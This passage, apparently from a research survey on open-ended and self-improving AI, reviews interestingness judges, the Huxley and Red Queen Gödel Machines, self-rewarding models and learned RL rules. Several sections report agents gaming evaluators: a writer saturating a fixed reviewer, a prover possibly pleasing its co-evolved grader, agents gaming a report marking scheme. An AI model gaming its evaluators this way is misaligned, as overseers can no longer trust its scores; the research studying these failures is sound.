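| Barely begun | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Guessing a coin toss | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent and the random agent both guess the coin toss correctly half the time, so q is zero apart from chance variation. A reward that peaks at a success rate of one half, like R-Zero's, would be at its maximum for the coin toss.

Learning progress does not solve the moving-goal problem, though. Each new position brings a little real progress, so the robot could keep collecting it indefinitely.

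### Asking a language model

In *OMNI*, Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) argue that people can recognize an interesting task but cannot define one, and that systems keep finding trivial ways to satisfy any formula. Two of the team, Lehman and Stanley, had this problem with novelty search, when their robots wandered out of the maze. The team proposes an interestingness model, which judges whether a new task or result is worth pursuing. A language model is a natural candidate because it has learned from a vast amount of text in which people describe what interests and bores them.

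OMNI repeats four steps:

1. Measure the agent's success rate on every task, and give tasks with more learning progress a higher chance of selection.
2. Tell a language model which tasks the agent already does well, and ask which of the available tasks are interesting.
3. Multiply the chance of selecting each boring task by 0.001.
4. Train the agent on tasks drawn with these chances.

Whether a task is interesting changes as the agent learns. Collecting wood is interesting when the agent has never done it, but becomes boring once the agent does it reliably.

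The researchers tested OMNI in three simulated worlds. In Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft, they mixed 15 worthwhile tasks with 90 dull variations, such as collecting two or three pieces of wood instead of one, and 1,023 tasks that they treated as impossible. BabyAI is a grid of small rooms with 1,364 tasks, each a chain of up to five instructions, such as opening a door and then picking up a ball. AI2-THOR, a realistic kitchen, had no fixed list of tasks, so GPT-4 proposed them and wrote conditions that a program could check.

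The table gives the median number of tasks learned over ten runs. A task counts as learned at a success rate of 20 percent in Crafter and BabyAI, and 60 percent in the kitchen.

| | Random choice of task | Learning progress only | OMNI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter, worthwhile tasks | 3 | 9 | 14 |
| Crafter, all tasks | 4 | 55 | 82 |
| BabyAI | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| AI2-THOR kitchen | 0 | 2 | 13 |

OMNI learned more of the dull Crafter tasks too, even though it rarely practised them. An agent learning to make an iron pickaxe has to gather a lot of wood along the way.

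In Crafter and BabyAI, the language model's judgements worked almost as well as a perfect list of which tasks were boring. But the researchers had more or less told the model the rule. In each of the Crafter prompt's three worked examples, a mastered task and any version differing only in number were boring, and everything else was interesting. In the BabyAI prompt, the researchers explained that recombinations of mastered tasks are boring. These results show that a model can apply such a rule to new cases, and OMNI also did well when the boring tasks were synonyms, such as gathering wood instead of collecting it. The results are weaker evidence that the model knows what people find interesting.

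GPT-4 received no examples in the kitchen environment, so the results there are a better test of its own judgement. However, the other two methods drew their tasks from random combinations of conditions, most of which were too hard to learn. OMNI's lead there may come more from proposing feasible tasks than interesting ones.

Zhang and colleagues expect any interestingness model to develop faults once a system optimizes against it. If they trained a task generator to produce tasks the model rates highly, for instance, a high rating might soon be a poor sign that a task is interesting. They suggest correcting the model with new human ratings as often as necessary.

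### Writing the environments as well

POET could manage without a judge of interest because it could only draw obstacle courses. Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024), in *OMNI-EPIC*, let a language model write environments in Python, which greatly widens the range of possible tasks and of pointless ones. Their system works as follows:

1. Pick a task from the archive at random and find the tasks most similar to it, including five that an agent learned and five that it failed.
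2. Show these to a language model, which describes a new task that should be interesting and neither too easy nor too hard.
3. Have a model write code for the world, the reward and a separate check for success. If the code crashes, the model sees the error and tries again, up to five times.
4. Ask another model whether the task is interesting compared with the ten most similar ones in the archive, and discard it if not.
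5. Train an agent on the task, starting from a copy of the agent that solved the most similar earlier task.
6. Run the success check. If the agent failed, revise the task and try again, then store the task as learned or failed.

The success check is separate from the reward because a good reward for training is often a poor test of success. A robot learning to run might be rewarded for speed and rhythmic leg movements, while the check only tests whether it has covered a certain distance. Training does not optimize the check directly, so the agent has less opportunity to game it.

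The experiments used a simulated robot that could drive, turn, jump and push things. In one run, agents learned 16 tasks and failed six. After an agent failed to cross a field of obstacles, the system produced an easier course with the same goal. After another agent failed to push a box on a moving platform, later platform tasks had no box.

Faldor and colleagues removed parts of the system to see what each contributed. The runs below were short, with one per altered version, so only the large differences mean much.

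| Version | Tasks learned |
|---|---|
| Full system | 16 |
| Task generator does not see failed tasks | 7 |
| Task generator sees random tasks instead of similar ones | 5 |
| Prompt asks for interesting tasks but not for learnable ones | 0 |

The last row suggests that asking a model for interesting tasks does little good unless the model also considers what the agent can do. Reusing earlier agents also helped, because what they had learned on earlier tasks carried over to new ones. In five repeated runs, agents that started from a copy of an earlier one learned a median of 63.2 percent of their tasks, compared with 36.8 percent for agents trained from scratch.

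In a larger test, Faldor and colleagues compared the full system with one version that had no archive and another that did not judge interest. They mapped the descriptions and code of all generated tasks and counted how many grid cells they filled. The full system filled significantly more cells than either reduced version. But these runs skipped training and assumed that agents had solved every task, so they measure the variety of the tasks, not what agents learned. In the shorter runs with training, the difference was not always significant.

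The researchers also extended ANNECS, the count of new environments that a system creates and solves, by requiring a language model to find each task interesting. This extended count rose throughout the runs. But the added requirement excluded no tasks, as one would expect, since a language model had already rejected those it found dull. The ordinary ANNECS count is better evidence, and the full system beat both reduced versions on that measure too. The runs covered only a few dozen tasks, too few to tell whether the count would level off.

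In the human comparison, 50 people watched videos of the robot and judged whether it had completed its task. They agreed with the automatic check 72.7 percent of the time. Errors this frequent matter because the archive determines which tasks come next. One generated task required the robot to pick up debris on a building site and put it in bins, though it cannot pick anything up. The code counted a brick as placed as soon as it touched the bin. The researchers did not ask the participants whether the tasks were interesting, so the study did not test the central claim.

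### Learning a measure for mathematics

Mathematics is a good place to study what makes something interesting, because a computer can produce true statements endlessly and almost all of them are dull. In the 1970s, Douglas Lenat's program AM explored set theory and number theory using 243 handwritten rules of thumb about what to try and what was worth pursuing. Its successor, EURISKO, could also rewrite its rules. HR, a program from 2000, instead used a few simple formulas, one of which favoured concepts that take few steps to construct.

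In *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation*, Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues (2025) tried to learn such a formula. Their environment, FERMAT, starts with a few concepts and builds new ones by fixed operations. For example, it can start from the relation "x times z equals y" and form "there is some z such that x times z equals y", which means x divides y. It can also propose conjectures and pass them to a theorem prover.

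A scoring program determines which concepts FERMAT builds on. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, writes many such programs, and each one guides several 60-second explorations. A program's own score is the average number of known concepts and theorems these explorations rediscover, out of 180 for number theory and 67 for a finite number system with 27 elements. The model then writes new programs based on the best ones. In the full method, EvoAbstract, a model also extracts useful pieces of code from successful programs and stores them for reuse.

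| How FERMAT chooses concepts | Starting from zero and counting | Starting from basic arithmetic | Finite number system |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 4.7 | 4.4 | 2.3 |
| Best formula from HR | 8.2 | 8.6 | 5.4 |
| Best of 64 programs GPT-4o wrote without feedback | 8.2 | 9.5 | 3.5 |
| Evolved programs | 10.2 | 22.4 | 11.3 |
| Evolved programs with reusable code (EvoAbstract) | 9.6 | 24.0 | 9.8 |

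Evolution helped a lot in two of the three settings, but the reusable code made no clear difference. On average, GPT-4o's programs did little better than chance because they favoured complicated, well-connected concepts that led away from the textbook. So a model that has read a lot of mathematics may still be unable to write down what makes a concept interesting.

The evolved programs led FERMAT to addition, multiplication, divisibility and, when it started from arithmetic, prime numbers. They also had flaws, such as scoring equality too highly, which filled the theory with empty statements. More importantly, the outer objective, the criterion used to evaluate a learned measure, was a fixed list of things people already knew. The experiment shows that a search can learn a measure that leads to known mathematics, but it does not test whether the same measure would lead to anything new.

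### Do the judgements match people's?

Gangloff (2026), in *What makes a theorem interesting?*, compared a language model's judgements with mathematicians' choices about theorems in Mathlib, a large library of computer-checked mathematics. These choices were which theorems contributors had marked as main results, which appeared on curated lists, and which had names. The model, Qwen2.5-32B, rated how significant mathematicians would consider each theorem. A second method used only measurable features, such as the length of the statement and proof, and how many areas of mathematics the proof draws on.

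Each score below is the chance that a method ranks a theorem that people singled out higher than one they did not. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Method | Main results | Curated lists | Named theorems |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often later proofs use the theorem | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Language model, seeing only the statement | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Measurable features | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
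| Language model and features together | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.84 |

When the model could also see the proof, it roughly matched the features on main results and named theorems and beat them on curated lists. So the model's judgement is useful, but the simple features do about as well on most of these choices, and combining the two works best. The model dates from 2024, so current ones could do better.

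Predicting later value is harder. For papers posted online between 2010 and 2018, the model scored 0.59 at picking out the results that later papers would cite. Predictions based on whether the authors stated a result in the introduction and whether they called it a theorem or a lemma scored 0.63. The authors' choices also predict citations poorly, so the model's low score is only a weak criticism of it. The model did at least as well at finding the main results of papers that appeared after its release, so its performance was not simply due to memorizing famous papers.

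Two harder cases matter more to a machine that explores on its own. When Gangloff gave the model a real theorem among slightly altered versions, it picked the real one 45 percent of the time, compared with 26 percent for guessing. A machine that explores will face this choice often, since most of what it generates will be a variation on something else. For definitions, the model scored only 0.55. Mathematicians value a definition mainly for what it later lets them do, which is hard to see in advance.

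Tests outside formal mathematics also give mixed results. *A Matter of Interest* (2025) compared twelve language models with crowd workers and with participants in the International Mathematical Olympiad. The Mistral models came closer to people's judgements of how interesting a problem was, while other families came closer on difficulty. The choice of model can therefore change what a search pursues, and a model that judges difficulty well may not judge interest well.

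*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) trained a model to predict which papers would have more impact, as measured by citations. The model could also do this for papers from later years and in fields absent from its training. A second model then learned to propose ideas that the first one rated highly. Zhang and colleagues expect an interestingness model to develop faults when used this way, so the first model's ratings would be weak evidence that the ideas are good.

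*IdeaTaste* (2026) examined more than 90,000 research proposals by AI agents and found that the agents' taste fell well short of that of human research communities. The agents drew on equally varied literature and often chose the same problems as human researchers, but they were much less likely to arrive at the same concrete approaches. If this holds generally, a model may be more useful for choosing a research direction than for choosing the next step.

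### Past taste as a guide

Judges that learn from human choices may lead a search back to what people already value. Gangloff's results partly support this. In Mathlib, the language model beat the measurable features only on curated lists, and Gangloff attributes this advantage to the model's knowledge of the canon, the results that people teach and list as landmarks. The model also beat the features on ordinary research papers, but Gangloff could not measure several of the features there. The available tests also cannot show that a model has better taste than people. FERMAT gets no credit for a useful concept missing from the textbook, and an agent with an original approach would look worse in *IdeaTaste* than one that matched a published paper.

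Those who build such judges reply that a search needs some guide. Tsoukalas and colleagues point out that the number of possible definitions and conjectures is enormous and that most are unproductive. On a smaller scale, only 15 of Crafter's 1,128 tasks were worthwhile, so an agent that chose at random spent about 1 percent of its practice on them. Faldor and colleagues add that a judge could generalize well beyond human data if it compared each new task with a growing archive of discoveries, but they have not tested this.

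Some evidence also suggests that taste is more than local custom. Gangloff found that a single weighting of the features kept 91 to 99 percent of the predictive power for each of the three groups of theorems, and that separate weightings for algebra, probability and other areas did no better. The weighting also partly transferred to two other libraries with different conventions. These results are consistent with mathematicians responding to real properties of theorems, such as a short statement with a long proof, although a shared education could explain some of the agreement.

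The reply makes a strong case for using human taste to decide where to look first, but a much weaker one for discarding everything the judge dislikes. The near-chance score on definitions is a reason for caution, because definitions are typical stepping stones. OMNI cuts a boring task's weight to a thousandth of what it was, and OMNI-EPIC discards the task, so neither would give an unpromising stepping stone much chance to prove useful. Gangloff suggests that an explorer keep new definitions provisionally and judge them by their later use. A system that keeps an archive of tasks could do the same by reserving a small share of training for tasks the judge rejected and checking whether agents that learned them did better later.

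## Can the evaluator improve along with the agent?

A search that optimizes against a fixed evaluator tends to exploit the evaluator's faults. One response is to improve the evaluator during the search. The Red Queen Gödel Machine (RQGM), a system from 2026, evolves agents together with the evaluators that score them, and checks each new evaluator against human labels or test results. It takes its search method from the Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM), which kept the benchmark fixed but changed how the search uses the scores.

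### Judging an agent by its descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) favours high-scoring parents, on the assumption that better coding agents produce better successors. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (HGM), Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) found that an agent's own score is a weak guide to how good its descendants will be. HGM therefore evaluates the agent's clade, meaning the agent and all its descendants.

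An agent's clade metaproductivity is the expected score of the best agent its clade will contain when the search ends. Nobody knows this during a search, so HGM estimates it from the clade's pooled results so far:

estimate = tasks the clade has passed / tasks the clade has attempted

Suppose each agent attempts 20 tasks. Agent A passes 12, and its two children pass 9 and 6. Agent B passes only 8, but its two children pass 12 and 13. A's clade has passed 27 of 60 attempts, or 45 percent, and B's has passed 33, or 55 percent. A rule based on individual scores would rank A above B, while HGM is more likely to build on B.

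The pooled rate is a rough substitute for the true quantity, because many bad children can outweigh one excellent child. HGM partly corrects for this by testing promising agents on more tasks, which gives them more weight in the pool. It also tests agents on one task at a time, so it can stop spending money on a bad agent early.

On 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, HGM's estimate had a correlation of 0.78 with the best score an agent's descendants reached, compared with 0.28 for the DGM's measure. These correlations give more weight to agents with more test results. Without that weighting, they were 0.51 and 0.41. The final agents were about equally good, with HGM's solving 34 of the 60 tasks and the DGM's solving 32, but HGM used less than half the processor time. A longer HGM search produced an agent that also improved on unseen tasks from a related benchmark, from 34.8 to 40.1 percent.

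All of these estimates are computed from benchmark results. Although HGM is more likely than the DGM to build on low-scoring agents that could lead to better ones, it optimizes the same objective.

### Changing the evaluator at checkpoints

*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) lets the evaluator change too. "Red Queen" refers to the hypothesis in biology that species must keep evolving just to keep up with one another. Each candidate in the archive is a folder of code containing several agents, such as a writer of scientific papers, a reviewer and a meta agent that edits them all.

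If the judge changes in the middle of a search, the old and new scores are no longer comparable. RQGM therefore divides the search into epochs, during which the evaluator stays frozen. For paper writing, it works as follows:

1. Freeze one reviewer as the official evaluator.
2. Run an HGM search in which the official reviewer accepts or rejects the papers of each new writer. Also test each candidate's own reviewer on an anchor, a set of papers that people have already accepted or rejected.
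3. At a checkpoint, compare the official reviewer with challengers from the archive by their accuracy on the anchor.
4. If a challenger has a higher estimated accuracy, make it the official reviewer. In a tie, keep the old one.
5. After a replacement, erase every score the old reviewer gave, recalculate the pooled rates and begin a new epoch. Scores that came from tests or human labels remain.

The estimate in the third step is deliberately cautious. Given a reviewer's results so far, there is a 95 percent probability that its true accuracy is higher than the estimate. A reviewer that is right on 80 of 100 papers gets an estimate of about 0.73 and beats one that is right on 9 of 10, which gets about 0.64.

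Erasing the old scores was essential. In a control run that kept them, the ranking of agents barely changed when the evaluator did, so the new evaluator had little influence on the search. But erasing scores means testing many agents again. To limit this retesting, RQGM places checkpoints after 1, 2, 4, 8 evaluations and so on, which keeps the total number of scores to redo below twice the number of evaluations in the run. With evenly spaced checkpoints, that total could grow with the square of the run's length.

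### What the anchor guarantees

Let Q(e) be an evaluator's true accuracy on the anchor and b(e) its estimated accuracy, and suppose that every estimate is within h of the truth. The new evaluator wins only if its estimate is at least as high as the old one's, so

Q(new) ≥ b(new) − h ≥ b(old) − h ≥ Q(old) − 2h

If h is 0.03 and the old reviewer's true accuracy is 0.80, the new reviewer's is at least 0.74. If the estimates are exact, accuracy on the anchor cannot fall. The bound applies to one replacement at a time, and estimates change as more results come in, so small losses could add up over several replacements.

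The guarantee does not cover work unlike the anchor. Two reviewers might agree on every human-written paper but disagree about a fluent AI-written paper with no real experiments. The anchor gives no reason to prefer either reviewer, yet the search may produce many such papers.

An anchor is in effect a benchmark for evaluators, so it can also saturate like any other benchmark. If it has N equally weighted examples and the search measures accuracy exactly, each new evaluator must get at least one more example right than the one it replaces, so there can be at most N replacements.

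### Results on code and robot rewards

Iacob and colleagues compared RQGM with a baseline that combines Hyperagents with HGM's search and keeps the evaluator fixed. The table shows how the best agents from each method performed on tasks the searches did not use.

| Task | Fixed evaluator | RQGM | Judge of the final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 75.0 percent (21 of 28 tasks) | 82.1 percent (23 of 28) | Hidden tests |
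| Polyglot | 69.9 percent (116 of 166 tasks) | 71.7 percent (119 of 166) | Hidden tests |
| Paper writing | 21.8 percent accepted | 40.5 percent accepted | Four AI reviewers |
| Proof writing | 3.73 points out of 7 | 4.33 points out of 7 | Three AI graders |

In the coding experiments, tests still scored the coder during the search, and a learned code reviewer provided a second assessment. RQGM solved two more DeepSWE tasks and three more Polyglot tasks than the baseline, differences that could easily be due to chance. When the DeepSWE agents used the same model with more reasoning effort, the gap shrank to one task.

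Better reviewing also probably did not cause the DeepSWE gain. The search replaced its reviewer eleven times, but it created the winning coder after only the third replacement. The reviewers it had promoted by then had accepted more than 90 percent of the failing patches they saw, so their verdicts were of little use. The reviewer may have helped indirectly, since 83 percent of the accepted code changes affected both the coder and the reviewer or code they shared.

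Only the last reviewer could usefully distinguish correct patches from failing ones. On 337 patches that an earlier reviewer had also judged, it accepted 19 percent of the failing patches, while the earlier reviewer accepted 85 percent. But it also accepted fewer of the correct patches, 47 percent compared with 89 percent. The last reviewer had by far the highest anchor score, so the anchor score did eventually identify a better reviewer.

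The reward-design experiment changed the tasks instead of the evaluator. As in Hyperagents, agents wrote reward functions that taught a simulated robot to walk, and were finally tested on making it jump. One version of the search used only ordinary walking tasks, while the other introduced obstacles after 20 evaluations and wider ones after 50. Iacob and colleagues ran five searches of each kind, with the same models and number of evaluations, and found that the changing tasks led to better jumping.

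This experiment comes close to testing whether fixed tasks hold self-improvement back. Its results support changing the tasks, but each search lasted only 125 evaluations, too few to show whether doing so would prevent a plateau. People also designed the obstacles and decided when to add them.

### Papers and proofs with AI judges

Paper writing shows the largest gain. Each writer received the titles and abstracts of 100 existing papers and wrote a paper for each. Four AI reviewers then judged these papers. One used a prompt from Sakana AI, one came from published Hyperagents code, one from the baseline search, and one from RQGM itself.

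All four reviewers accepted more papers from the RQGM writer than from the baseline writer. Without RQGM's own reviewer, which evolved with the writer, average acceptance still rises from 25.7 to 43.7 percent, so the gain does not depend on that reviewer. The search that produced the best writer used about five times as many tokens as the baseline's search, but another RQGM writer reached 38.8 percent with about as many tokens as the baseline.

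No person judged the papers. The writer became better at convincing several AI reviewers, including some it had not trained against, but this does not establish that the papers contained better science.

A separate experiment shows why a fixed reviewer is a problem. When Iacob and colleagues prevented the reviewer from being replaced, it eventually accepted all 75 of the writer's validation papers, so it could no longer distinguish better writers from worse ones. People had accepted only half of the human-written papers in the data. The fixed reviewer's accuracy on the anchor was 78 percent, compared with 91 percent for the reviewer from a search that allowed replacement.

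The proof-writing results are less favourable. RQGM's prover scored 4.33 on average, compared with 4.07 for a hand-designed prover, because it wrote more proofs that were nearly complete. But the hand-designed prover wrote more proofs that earned full marks. The table shows the percentage of proofs that each grader gave full marks, with 20 problems per prover.

| Prover | ProofAutoGrader | Baseline's grader | RQGM's grader | Average |
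|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-designed | 55.0 | 55.0 | 55.0 | 55.0 |
| Fixed-evaluator baseline | 45.0 | 45.0 | 45.0 | 45.0 |
| RQGM | 40.0 | 45.0 | 60.0 | 48.3 |

RQGM's grader gave full marks more often than the other graders did, but only when grading RQGM's prover. Without its grades, that prover's average score falls to 4.03, slightly below the hand-designed prover's 4.08. The prover may have learned to satisfy the grader it evolved with. Its proofs may also have deserved the higher marks, because the grader had learned to credit proofs that cite standard results briefly, and it agreed with human grades better than the other graders did.

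Only human grading of these proofs could settle the question. *Grading the Grader* (2026) similarly concludes that a data-analysis agent's grade reflects both the agent's mistakes and the grader's, and that separating them requires human calibration.

The grader is a more convincing success. It started with only an instruction to choose one of four labels, without a marking scheme. The search gave it a procedure for identifying the key steps of a solution, checking whether the student had proved them and converting the result into marks. It then outperformed the baseline's grader on human-graded proofs at a third of the search cost. But in an experiment with another model, letting the grader's code evolve under a fixed official evaluator produced a grader that agreed with human grades 65.7 percent of the time, compared with 67.3 percent for the full method.

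### Correcting a bias towards AI writing

Model judges have their own biases. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (2026) describes judges that favour models similar to themselves and sometimes invent criteria. In the RQGM experiments, the baseline's reviewer accepted AI-written papers 1.42 to 1.91 times as often as human-written ones, a bias that an anchor of human-written papers cannot reveal.

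Iacob and colleagues addressed it with an adversarial pool. Whenever a new reviewer takes over, the pool fills with the AI-written papers that the old reviewer had accepted. Reviewers then earn part of their score by rejecting those papers:

score = ½ × accuracy on papers people accepted + ¼ × accuracy on papers people rejected + ¼ × share of the pool rejected

A reviewer that rejects everything scores 0 + ¼ + ¼ = ½, and so does one that accepts everything. To score higher, a reviewer has to discriminate between papers.

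The search found a reviewer that accepted 32 percent of human-written papers and 29 to 31 percent of papers by RQGM's writers. This removed most of the difference in acceptance rates, but the reviewer was too strict with the human-written papers, 50 percent of which human reviewers had accepted. It was 80 percent accurate on these papers, compared with 84 percent for the reviewer it replaced and 88 percent for the baseline's reviewer.

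Equal acceptance rates also do not prove that a reviewer is fair. A fair reviewer would accept fewer of the AI-written papers if they were worse and more if they were better. The pool assumes that every AI-written paper the old reviewer accepted deserves rejection, and the researchers did not have people check that assumption.

### Models that reward themselves

The earlier *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) went further in one respect, by letting a model's judgement change without testing each new version against an anchor. It used one model both to write answers and to judge them. For each prompt, the model wrote four answers and scored each out of five. Training then made answers like the best one more likely and answers like the worst less likely. The updated model wrote and judged the answers in the next round.

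The model learned from human judgement mainly at the start, through 3,200 example answers and 1,630 example evaluations that agreed with people's rankings. From the first trained version to the third, the share of its answers that GPT-4 preferred to GPT-4 Turbo's rose from 9.9 to 20.4 percent. The model also became better at judging answers, but not at mathematics or logical reasoning, and Yuan and colleagues expected the gains to level off.

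*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains that such a loop can stall when training improves the answers but doesn't improve the judge, which then gives less useful feedback and becomes easier to exploit. A successor called Meta-Rewarding also trains the model's judgment by having it evaluate its own evaluations. It has to counteract judges' tendency to prefer long answers. For mathematics, *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) proposes having the model judge each step of its reasoning instead of the whole answer.

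None of these changes gives the model an independent source of truth. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a simple form of self-rewarding, where the reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability the model already gives it. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer a probability of 0.6 and the right one 0.3. The rewards are −0.51 and −1.20, so training strengthens the wrong answer. Such a loop can make a model that is usually right more consistent, but it cannot correct a mistake the model is confident about.

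### How many labels does an evaluator need?

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Grades the Grader?*, used an anchor of only ten reference items to evolve a scoring rule alongside an agent's skills. The rule combines small programs that each detect one kind of flaw. The search rewards agreement with the ten items and with the consensus about unlabelled work, and the researchers audit the rule on a second anchor that the search never uses.

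The method was tested on writing code, querying company databases and writing reports. Guided by the evolved rule, the agents improved 88 to 110 percent as much as they did when guided by correct answers or the best available marking scheme.

The small anchor was essential to this result, but it worked only together with outside checks. Without its safeguards, the scoring rule degenerated until it detected nothing useful. Even with them, the agents learned to game the marking scheme for reports. A separate judge detected this, and adding one flaw detector fixed the problem. A judge that took the task into account then preferred the new reports to the original agent's in 77 percent of the comparisons that had a winner.

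*DUET* (Gao, Pal and colleagues, 2026) relies on labels even less. Its system keeps the models frozen and alternately revises the instructions of a solver and a grader. To revise the solver's instructions, an update agent reads the grader's criticisms and checks them against the solver's work. To revise the grader's instructions, the update agent looks for weaknesses in how the grader examined that work. Neither revision uses correct answers. The system normally uses a labelled validation set to choose which versions to keep, but runs of fixed length without it did about as well.

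DUET's solvers outperformed those from two methods with fixed graders on four benchmarks, which included spreadsheet editing and answering questions from documents, even when the fixed-grader methods could use the benchmark's own evaluator. This is good evidence that a capable model can improve a grader for a while without labels. The update agent can open the solver's files and search the web, which gives it information that a self-rewarding model lacks. The experiments do not establish that the grader would stay reliable in a much longer search.

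Another way to avoid a fixed scale is to compare candidates with one another. *Escher-Loop* evolves both agents that solve mathematical optimization problems and optimizer agents that improve those solvers. It rates the optimizers by wins and losses between the agents they produce. A relative rating has no maximum, but these wins and losses still depend on scores from a given set of problems.

### How far does the target move?

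In RQGM, the agents' target changes. A writer that satisfies one reviewer may later have to satisfy a stricter one, and the search discards the writer's earlier successes. But the criterion for choosing reviewers stays almost fixed, because human decisions about a fixed set of papers determine which reviewer wins. In the DeepSWE experiment, the fixed set consisted of patches labelled by the benchmark's tests, so the tests both scored the coder and determined its reviewer.

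Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that a good anchor keeps evaluators accurate but confines them to the distinctions it already makes. In their earlier blog post, Iacob and colleagues suggest adding richer objectives and using the anchor only as a safeguard. The adversarial pool is a first attempt. Because the pool changes after each replacement, the guarantee becomes weaker:

next score of the new evaluator ≥ current score of the old evaluator − 2h − d

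Here d is the most that any evaluator's score can change when the pool changes. The pool contributes a quarter of the score, so d can be as large as 0.25. The other three quarters still come from human decisions, and people also chose the weights and the rule for filling the pool.

More importantly, a search can now work on tasks that have no automatic test, provided people have labelled some examples. If the agents begin to produce a new kind of work, people have to label examples of that too, just as they have to keep supplying new benchmarks. But labelling ten or a hundred pieces of work is usually much easier than building a new benchmark.

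## Can a machine discover its own learning objective?

The evaluators in the Red Queen Gödel Machine judge finished work, such as a paper or a patch. To produce good work, an agent first has to learn from experience, and people usually write its learning rule. Meta-learning automates the search for that rule and is the second pillar of Clune's AI-generating algorithm.

### Two loops

Meta-learning runs one learning process inside another. In the inner loop, an agent with weights θ acts in an environment and updates its weights by a rule U, which has adjustable parameters m:

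θₖ₊₁ = U_m(θₖ, experience)

In a simple case, m is one number, such as the size of each update. It can also be all the weights of a neural network that calculates the update.

The outer loop adjusts m to make the inner loop work better. If R_e(θ_N) is the return that an agent reaches in environment e after N updates, the outer loop looks for

m* = the m that maximizes E[R_e(θ_N)]

where E is the average over environments and chance events. People still supply the environments, how often each one appears, the return R, the number of updates and the general form of U.

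How common each game is can decide which learning rule scores higher. Suppose rule A produces agents that score 40 in a maze and 80 in a ball game, while rule B produces agents that score 65 in both. If the two games are equally common, B has the higher average, 65 to 60. If the ball game is three times as common as the maze, A has the higher average, 70 to 65.

A claim that a machine has learned its own objective could mean that it learned the update rule U, an inner reward that replaces R while the agent learns, or R itself.

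### From learned rewards to learned rules

In 2009, Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto posed the optimal-reward problem. They separated the reward used to train an agent from the fitness measure its designer uses to judge it, and asked which reward leads to the highest fitness. The best reward can differ from the fitness measure. Suppose a simulated animal's fitness is the amount it eats, but it can eat only when it isn't thirsty. A reward that also counts drinking could help it learn faster.

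Machines can now find such rewards. In the Hyperagents experiments, agents wrote the inner reward functions for a jumping robot, while people chose the outer measure, the robot's height.

Other researchers tried to automate more of the learning process. Evolved Policy Gradients (2018) learned a loss function, the quantity an agent reduces as it trains. According to *Learning to Optimize for Reinforcement Learning* (2023), this function took the agent's history into account and made learning much more efficient.

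*Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh et al., 2020) describes a method for learning an entire update rule, called Learned Policy Gradient. In most hand-designed rules, an agent predicts its future reward and corrects each prediction using its own later predictions, which is called bootstrapping. With Learned Policy Gradient, the agent instead outputs a list of numbers with no assigned meaning. The outer loop learns how to update these numbers and how to use them to improve the agent's behaviour. In doing so, it found its own alternative to predicting reward, along with a form of bootstrapping. The rule was trained only on toy environments but still worked to some extent on Atari video games.

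### How DiscoRL works

DiscoRL, which Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2025, applies this idea on a much larger scale. Its agents have five outputs:

- the policy, which gives the probability of each action
- a list of predictions about the current situation, with no assigned meaning
- a similar list for each possible action
- an estimate of each action's value
- an additional prediction about the policy

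The learned rule is a second network, called the meta-network. It reads backwards through a short stretch of experience, including the agent's outputs, the rewards and any signal that the game has ended. It produces targets for the policy and the two lists of predictions, and the agent moves these outputs towards them. For example, if the agent goes left with a probability of 0.5 and the target is 0.7, the update makes going left more likely. People designed the rules for training the agent's other two outputs.

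The meta-network starts with random weights, so its first targets are useless. To improve it, the system trains many agents in parallel and calculates a meta-gradient, which shows how a change to the meta-network would affect the agents' returns:

∂R/∂m = ∂θ/∂m × ∂R/∂θ

Suppose that raising one parameter of the meta-network by 0.01 raises one of an agent's weights by 0.02, and that the return rises by 5 points per unit of that weight. The change then raises the return by 0.1 points. The system tracks these effects over only a limited number of updates. Goldie, Wang and colleagues point out in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (2025) that this shortcut can bias the result.

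*GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026) reports that DiscoRL also replaced each agent with a fresh one after 20 to 200 million steps. The rule therefore had to work for both new and experienced agents.

### What DiscoRL achieved

The first large discovery run used 57 Atari games and produced a rule called Disco57. A reader's summary of the *Nature* paper, *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), reports that Disco57 averaged 13.86 across the middle half of its results on those games, on a scale where random play scores 0 and a human player scores 1. This was higher than the score of any earlier published rule designed by people.

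Because Disco57 came from those same games, its results on other games are better evidence that the rule is general. It outperformed published methods on ProcGen, a set of games with randomly generated levels. It also reached third place on the leaderboard of a 2021 competition in the dungeon game NetHack, without any rewards or subtasks designed for that game.

*disco rl* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025) describes a second rule, Disco103, discovered from Atari, ProcGen and a set of 3D tasks called DMLab-30. According to *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms*, Disco103 did about as well as Disco57 on Atari and better on every other benchmark. These included three that neither rule had trained on: NetHack, the survival game Crafter and the puzzle game Sokoban. Disco103 reached human level on Crafter.

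Oh and colleagues conclude that the discovered rule improves as the training environments become more numerous, varied and complex. This is plausible, but comparing Disco57 with Disco103 does not isolate the effect of variety, because Disco103 also used nearly twice as much computation (2,048 processor cores for 60 hours, compared with 1,024 for 64 hours).

The predictions with no assigned meaning often spiked shortly before a large reward, and they carried information about how random the agent's later choices would be. DiscoRL therefore found new things for an agent to predict, rather than only tuning a human-designed rule.

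### Testing the rule under other conditions

Gaspard tested the released Disco103 rule with much smaller agents and far less training. The Atari agents read the game's memory instead of its images. The table compares average scores with those of DQN, a well-known rule that people designed in 2013, and with those of GREMLIN, Gaspard's own learned rule, both before and after it was trained. Higher scores are better, so in Acrobot, where scores are negative, those closer to zero are better.

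| Task | Untrained rule | GREMLIN | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −499 | −227 | −97 | −82 |
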